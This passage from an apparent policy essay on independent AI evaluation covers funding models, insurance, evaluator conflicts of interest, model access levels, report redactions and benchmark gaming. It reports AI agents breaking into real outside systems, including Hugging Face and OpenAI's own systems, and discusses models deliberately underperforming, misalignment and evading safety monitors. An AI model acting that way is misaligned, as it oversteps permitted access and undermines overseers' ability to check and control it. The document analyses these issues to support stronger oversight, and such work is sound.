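The remedy would be harder to apply to AI evaluation. The re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings and the auditor's pointed to a bad audit. Two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because one gave the model better tools or a larger budget. A lenient AI evaluator is also more likely to ask a narrow question or word the findings gently than to invent a number, and a second measurement would not catch either of those.

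Random assignment also worked in a market with dozens of interchangeable audit firms. For some AI risks there may be only two or three competent evaluators, and drawing one at random would not change much. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would pay for evaluators it could not choose. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to shut off plants' utilities, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of plants at least once. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could decline the evaluation.

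Credit rating agencies, like AI evaluators, sell expert judgement about future failures, which nobody can re-check a week later. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of debt could shop among agencies for a generous rating. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's internal surveillance team rated complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment.

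### Other ways to pay for evaluation

Choosing an evaluator and paying it are separate powers, and the main funding models divide them differently.

| Funding model | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | The developer | The developer |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator volunteers, if the developer agrees | Donors |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers, voluntarily |
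| Levy | A body named in law | Developers, compulsorily |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | Developers or taxpayers |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium |

Developer fees have the practical advantage of growing with the demand for evaluations. Philanthropic funding removes the fee, but the developer still controls access. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support a profession. A field that depends on a few donors may test thoroughly for the dangers that worry them and neglect others.

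Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund instead. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year, and an independent non-profit would choose and pay the evaluators. One contribution at the top of that range would equal more than half the yearly budget of the UK's AISI. No single company could punish an evaluator by withholding its fee, but all the contributors might dislike an evaluator that was strict with everyone, and a voluntary contributor can leave. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding.

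A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small one could greatly expand the field. But it would require a law, and companies would lobby over the rate and over who spends the money. Assignment by a regulator comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. The regulator needs little expertise to draw names from a list, but a lot to decide who belongs on it and to check their work. A government that chooses the evaluator can choose one that suits its politics.

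Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study, but they want to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers and IVOs to hold financial interests in each other, but developers would still hire the IVOs.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

In an essay that the Institute for Law and AI republished, Weil proposes putting insurers in charge of verification. Large developers would have to carry liability insurance for harm their systems cause to others. The insurer would assess the developer itself or hire an evaluator to do it. It would lose money on claims if it set the premium too low and lose the client if it set the premium too high. Developers could still shop around, but a lenient insurer, unlike a lenient IVO, would have to cover the resulting claims.

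Weil also thinks insurance would require less of the government. Supporters of licensed IVOs expect officials to revoke the licences of IVOs that grade too easily. To do that well, officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the IVOs, and lawmakers turned to IVOs because officials lacked that expertise. With insurance, the government would set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers were solvent, as it already does in other markets.

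In 1894, fire insurers backed the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), because they paid when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Manufacturers now pay UL directly. Weil argues that this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want honest tests. But an AI agent that attacks a stranger's computers does not directly harm its developer's customers.

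The plan weakens when losses exceed what an insurer can pay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover and each year faces a 1% chance of an accident costing $5 billion and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The public's expected loss is $50 million a year from accidents and $1 billion from catastrophes. The insurer's expected loss from catastrophes is only $10 million, because its payments stop at $10 billion. Its premium would therefore reflect about $60 million of a $1.05 billion risk, or less than 6%. A safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to the public but $5 million to the insurer. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

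Weil accepts that insurers would have no more at stake in such disasters than a paid auditor has, and proposes other tools for dealing with these risks. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Every frontier developer might owe a share of the damage from any one developer's catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do. Courts could award punitive damages for near misses, and the government could share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism. But the terrorism programme caps payouts at $100 billion a year, and Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

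Weil's best reply is that many of the same precautions prevent both small and large disasters. The failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, weakened safeguards and breached containment, could also occur in a much worse incident. This argument is persuasive for security and monitoring, but less so for a danger that rarely causes small claims, such as a model's ability to help design a pandemic virus. Somebody other than the insurer would have to pay for evaluations of such dangers.

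Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, is more hopeful about rare disasters. Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm but finished the research before joining it, points to nuclear power. Nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. Still, Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover. The biggest companies may insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would bring back the original conflict of interest. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers own together. Because members would split the cost of accidents, they would have good reason to watch one another, but they would also all want standards that none of them found too expensive.

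Even for ordinary losses, an insurer wants to reduce claims, which does not always reduce harm. Trout describes cyber insurers who supplied lawyers to stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. An evaluator working for such an insurer might find a serious fault and have to keep quiet about it, which is a good reason to insist on Weil's disclosure rule.

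Another question is whether insurance or verification should come first. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers who cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Freedman and Hadfield (Fortune, 2026) expect independent verification to make an insurance market possible. If they are right, insurers would need competent evaluators before they could set useful prices, and someone else would have to fund those evaluators until then.

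### What evaluators accept from developers

For now, evaluators mostly write their own rules about money. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has received model access from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, along with free tokens that it describes as "significant". It now bans gifts from developers' staff, but Barnes once wrote that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR also lists AISI among its supporters, so agreement between the two is not entirely independent evidence.

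Apollo Research charges developers market rates and refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. There is a good case for charging, because a fee for a defined job is easier to disclose and judge than a series of favours, and a developer that gets free evaluations is in effect subsidised by donors. But a paid evaluator can lose the client. Apollo could also end up with a side contract if a developer it evaluates bought the software it plans to sell for monitoring AI agents. In 2026 Apollo announced a pilot in which six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months, which should teach them far more than a few days of outside testing but will also bring the two staffs closer.

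FAR.AI, which tests how well AI safeguards resist attack, accepts paid consulting work. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from for-profit developers and to make clear which of its research was informed by paid work. It says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish. Epoch AI lists its paying clients, including xAI, which bought model evaluations in 2025.

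These policies are hard to compare because free access rarely has a published price. Suppose one evaluator receives $2 million in fees and another receives computing credits worth $2 million. The second can truthfully say it takes no money from developers, but losing the credits could end just as much of its research. Evaluators could fix this by publishing the market value of what they receive and what they could still do without it.

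### Shares, job moves and the shortage of experts

An individual evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a direct stake in the result. Someone who holds $2 million of a developer's stock would lose $100,000 if a damaging report cut the company's value by 5%. Many of the people who know frontier systems best got such shares by working for a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell the shares for some time. Owning an index fund that includes an AI company creates a much weaker stake, and banning evaluators from holding such funds as well would exclude many people with ordinary pensions.

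Evaluators who used to work for a developer may have to judge work done by friends, or decisions they helped to make. Those who hope for a job at a developer have a reason not to annoy its managers. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, a minimum wait before someone can move from one side to the other or work on an audit of a former employer. Long waits are a problem in AI, because a specialist's knowledge of a company's systems may be badly out of date after a year or two.

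Limits on the share of revenue from any one client address the organisation's dependence instead of the individual's. Because a firm that audited only frontier developers would struggle to stay below the usual 10% or 15%, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that audit firms could take on other work. A firm that earned 60% of its income elsewhere could audit three frontier developers of equal size and get about 13% from each. However, a revenue limit would not count free access provided by developers, so METR's dependence on them would be measured as zero.

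Critics of strict rules rightly argue that an auditor with no conflicts of interest is not much use if they don't understand the model. The compromise in Brundage and colleagues' paper therefore applies the strictest rules only to the lead auditor and lets people with ties do supporting work. The audit firm would have to justify any departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

The paper acknowledges that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest who does all the work. It suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature helps only if the lead auditor can tell when the subcontractor is wrong, which may not be possible on highly technical questions.

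The few AI experts without shares or recent jobs at a developer might be better used to re-check audits, as colleges did in Gujarat. Those colleges had nothing to gain from the plants' future business, and they repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. The AI experts could choose parts of an audit at random, repeat them, and publish any disagreement. Specialists with ties could then do most of the testing, knowing that an expert without ties might check any part of it.

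## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Repeating part of an audit works only if the second expert can see what the first one saw, and the developer usually decides what evaluators can see. Controlling access lets a developer change a finding without changing the test. Suppose a model gives usable help with a cyberattack once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with time for 300 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, but one with time for 3,000 has only a 5% chance, so the developer would probably look better if it allowed less time.

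Evaluators get from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model, and some get no access before release, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developer also chooses which version of the model to give the evaluator. An early version may be weaker than the one customers get. A finished product may have filters that block dangerous requests before they reach the model, in which case the evaluator learns about the filters but little about what the model could do if someone got past them.

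Background information affects where an evaluator looks. An evaluator who knows that the developer's staff had trouble with one type of request can start there rather than risk spending the whole week elsewhere.

### What each degree of access can rule out

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. The table also covers testing a product after its release and inspecting the company itself.

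| Access | What the evaluator can do | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Test what customers use | Abilities hidden by filters, and any harm done before the test |
| Black-box: send inputs to an unreleased model and read its outputs | Find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release | Abilities that better prompts or further training would bring out |
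| Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Measure behaviour more precisely | Abilities that appear only after further training |
| White-box: see all the internals and retrain the model | Look for abilities the model hides or refuses to use | Risks from how the company uses and guards the model |
| Company records and staff interviews | Check how the company trained, monitored and approved the model | False or missing records |

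A developer can make black-box access more informative by switching off the filters, providing a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests, and showing the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed at a task or declined to try.

Moving from black-box to grey-box access mostly improves precision. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who sees only the answers must ask many times to estimate how often the model picks the dangerous one, while an evaluator who sees the probabilities needs only one query.

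White-box access helps evaluators tell whether a model lacks an ability or is deliberately underperforming, since the two can look the same. Evaluators with this access can retrain the model on examples of the task, which may reveal a hidden ability. Retraining can't prove that an ability is absent, because a more skilled attempt might still bring it out.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what this means in practice. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, similarly asks for "sufficient" technical access. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make the Code's wording more concrete:

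- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a release with significantly greater capabilities.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a dramatic jump in capabilities, or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

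They match these levels to three phrases in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own reading, and they expect the standards to change. Under this reading, a developer could offer only queries and minimal information and still say that it followed best practice.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Full access to a model still reveals little about whether its developer monitors it properly or could stop someone from stealing it. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the whole audit, according to how much confidence it can justify. They call their grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

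- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

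Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think the top two levels are impossible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. They want auditors to have evidence in proportion to the scope of the audit, including training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

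The main difficulty in reaching the top level is proving that nothing is missing. An auditor who asks for every record of a model misbehaving inside the company, and receives 50, may have no way of knowing whether there were 500.

Records can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases where Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth break-in among them. Without the outside request, the company might not have discovered the fourth case.

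### Hiding the test from the developer

Evaluators also have test questions to protect. When they test a model on the developer's computers, the developer can usually record the questions and can then train the model on them.

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 dangerous requests and the model answers 80, or 40%. The developer trains it to refuse those requests, and in a second round it answers 10, or 5%. If it still answers 35% of new dangerous requests, the second result is one-seventh of the true rate. A developer can train on the evaluator's requests by accident if logged conversations end up in the training data.

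Developers should fix the problems that evaluators find, so a ban on using the results would defeat much of the purpose of testing. Evaluators usually compromise by sharing some of the questions and keeping the rest secret for a retest. But the developer can see the secret questions once the evaluator sends them to its servers. Evaluators who work inside a company may be even more exposed, because they often use its equipment.

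One remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads an encrypted model, the evaluator loads encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the results that both agreed to share. This keeps the model private from the evaluator and the questions private from the developer. Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that someone ran a computation correctly but does not reveal the private data used.

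Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before companies can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time. Somebody must also confirm that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses, and a developer that can't see the questions can't point out a faulty one. A trusted third party could examine disputed questions, but would then need access to both sides' secrets.

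### Developers' security reasons

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a real cyberattack, and a leaked account of how to get past a safety filter would help attackers. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used the probabilities a model returns to work out parts of its internal design. An evaluator that works for several companies might also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

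The most detailed attempt to sort these dangers comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set six types of access against seven categories of risk. The access types range from simple queries to a model's internals, its training data and the computers it runs on. The risks are:

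- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

The paper gives each combination an indicative severity rating. It proposes technical, procedural and contractual protections, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

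The matrix is useful because it turns a general worry about security into specific risks that people can negotiate. If the main danger is that an evaluator's account stays open after the work ends, the developer can set the account to expire instead of refusing access to the model's internals. The principle of "least privilege" similarly gives evaluators only the access their particular test requires.

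The ratings reflect the judgement of the 39 experts consulted, including staff from frontier developers and evaluation groups. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the matrix a work in progress, and it leaves out openly available models and access for government regulators. The severity ratings measure how bad a leak would be, but a developer deciding whether to cut off access also has to consider which dangers the evaluator would then miss.

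Most of the protections, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts, background checks and logs of who opened which file, are familiar from other industries. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. Evaluators can also limit what their own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The drawback is that fewer colleagues can check their work.

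Security measures also take up developers' time, which is scarce just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard protocols and a dedicated contact person, so that developers and evaluators don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

### Who controls the report

Once an evaluator has seen confidential information, the developer usually wants a say in what the evaluator publishes. The terms are generally set in individual contracts that the public rarely sees. A right to comment lets the developer correct mistakes, a right to redact lets it remove evidence, and a right to veto publication lets it stop the public from learning that an evaluation took place.

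A veto can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. If a company commissioned ten reviews and vetoed two of the three unfavourable ones, the public would see eight reviews, only one of them unfavourable.

METR's contracts show how much these terms can vary. Some of its earlier agreements required it to submit reports to companies for approval. For the public report on its four-company pilot, METR sent the companies a draft only as a courtesy, a week before publication, and corrected some details after they commented.

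Evaluators can judge redactions more easily when they have access to the unredacted text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could tell whether the redacted passages mattered. In a later review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined non-public material from Anthropic with its own measurements of the model, which made METR less dependent on the company's account.

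Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct errors without undue influence over the conclusions. The public could get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full version. That way, at least people with the power to act on the evidence would see it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report

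In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers its own models posed between February and July. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. If one of these claims turned out to be weak, the overall risk might still be low because of the others.

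Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers adjusted some wording and improved part of their method but changed none of their conclusions.

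METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with the rating would miss the most important part of the review, because the main reason for agreement could disappear as models improve.

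The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Publishing such examples could help someone evade the monitors, which is a good reason to keep them private. But without METR's assessment, people who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

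By the time this review appeared, Anthropic had agreed to different terms for future work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was starting to receive the employee-like access the company had promised in September. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It hoped evaluators could instead see the information and share their evidence and reasoning.

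Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company gave up its veto over their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it kept the power to require some redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

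METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used a table to describe the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent redaction because readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

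Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to dismiss. If publishing its research methods helped rivals build dangerous systems faster, the audit could add to the risk. But the redactions would also protect the company's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

METR still disagreed with the company under the new terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

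More access therefore gave METR a better basis for its judgement but left the public with less of the underlying evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why this is a problem for the whole field. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Showing the full evidence to a regulator would allow a second opinion but would not let other researchers learn from it or improve the methods.

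### Six days inside OpenAI

METR had accepted tighter limits that summer, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes.

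Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR first spent two days at OpenAI. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, the company invited them back twice, for two more days each time. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The extra time allowed them to correct at least one misunderstanding. They had thought a term the agents kept using was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

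OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR reported that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

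METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It stood by its conclusions, but the worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, which shows that a developer can influence a report without requesting changes.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents. In OpenAI's defence, no law required it to give outside investigators any access, and it shared far more data after METR complained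 about gaps.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's team at OpenAI had to rely largely on transcripts to infer why the agents acted as they did. Running the model again under slightly different conditions would let investigators test those inferences.

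### Testing without an invitation

Researchers whom no developer has invited must rely on public products, whose terms of service may forbid users to bypass safeguards. Researchers have to try to bypass the safeguards to find out whether they work. The company could respond by closing a researcher's account or threatening to sue. It could also enforce the rule selectively, tolerating friendly researchers and shutting out critics.

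A safe harbour is a promise that researchers who follow certain rules will not face penalties such as lawsuits or account closures. Legislators can protect researchers from lawsuits, but a researcher whose account has been closed still can't run the test, so companies would also need to promise not to close accounts over research that follows the rules. Brundage and colleagues want both lawmakers and developers to introduce targeted safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing.

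They would make the protection depend on following established good practice, to avoid a gap in liability. Suppose a tester got a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen and posted the answer online. With blanket immunity, the tester might not be liable for any resulting harm. A narrower rule could protect the test itself, but only if the tester reported the result privately and did not publish the dangerous details.

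A company can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, since both may send the same requests. Asking researchers to register with the company first would solve this, but it would also let the company turn away its critics and anticipate the tests. A university or an independent body could vouch for researchers instead, but people without such connections, who have also found serious flaws in software, might struggle to get approval.

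Even a generous safe harbour would leave uninvited researchers with the weakest form of access. Filters could still hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits could keep the researchers from running enough tests to find rare failures. The researchers also could not test models that a company uses only internally.

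## Funding and control of public benchmarks and leaderboards

Outsiders can run a public benchmark on a released model without the developer's invitation. But the score may depend on who paid for the benchmark, who holds the questions and answers, who may try the test in private, and who decides which results to publish.

A developer that has the test's answers but never trains a model on them can still run the test on dozens of trial versions and keep the changes that raise the score. This may make the model better at the test than at mathematics or programming in general. A developer that can run the test privately can also publish only its best result.

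### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss problems by email or write them in online editors, to prevent leaks. Many contributors assumed that only Epoch would hold the questions and run the test.

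According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI announced on 20 December that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0%. In a new version of its paper released the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't mention that the company had access to the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, then complained that contributors had not known about the company's involvement.

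Epoch AI described its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions except for a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI had run the test itself when it announced a record score, and its rivals could not practise on the problems.

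Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in a comment on the LessWrong post. The contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder. However, Epoch later acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying. It had told only some of them. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information.

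Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing, but one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had complied. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* notes that a ban on training also wouldn't stop OpenAI from using the test to choose between trial versions of a model. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and it had the problems for only a few months before it announced o3.

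The best safeguard was the held-out set of problems, whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. Under the final terms, OpenAI would still receive the 50 held-out questions without the solutions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that these terms ruled out a test on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance.

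Epoch's test of the publicly released o3 produced a lower score than OpenAI had announced. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch's possible explanations, including that OpenAI used a more powerful setup, more computing or a different selection of problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an earlier o3, said the released version was a different model. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, but because OpenAI ran the first test, outsiders could not tell how much each of these differences mattered.

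### What the held-out problems show

Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's access to FrontierMath when it reports a score on the benchmark. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* also compares the model's results on problems with and without held-out solutions.

| Problems | What OpenAI could see | Number | GPT-5.4 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Questions and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3 | Questions only | 53 | 42% |
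| Tier 4 | Questions and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4 | Neither | 20 | 55% |

In Tiers 1–3 the model did better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but in Tier 4 it did much better on problems OpenAI had no access to. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern in Tier 4, where five of the eight problems it solved were ones OpenAI couldn't see, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

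This is mild evidence that access to the solutions did not inflate the scores much. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 15 points. The held-out problems may also have been easier or harder than the rest.

When a test set is private, fewer people can find its mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42% of the problems had errors. Epoch fixed 135 and removed 12. By then, developers had been quoting FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the others.

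A newer Epoch benchmark uses problems that no mathematician has solved, so no one holds an answer key that could leak. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that the benchmark includes a problem only if a computer can check a proposed solution. A correct solution is valuable however the developer got it. But this approach works only for questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to check, which excludes most questions about whether a model is safe.

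Epoch AI relies mainly on donors for funding, but its 2026 projects with OpenAI include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. This gives it a small stake in the industry's success, though not obviously in any one company's benchmark score.

### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. On Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

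Chatbot Arena has no fixed answer key for developers to obtain, because users keep writing new requests, but developers could still choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million Arena contests between models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under false names and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten. The paper found no private variants from academic labs.

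Companies also get data from Arena, because users' requests to their models pass through the companies' own systems. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

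Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. Their interest in the outcome is a reason for caution, but much of their evidence consists of counts that Arena could check against its own records.

The size of the advantage is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several variants and publishes the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

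### Publishing the best of ten

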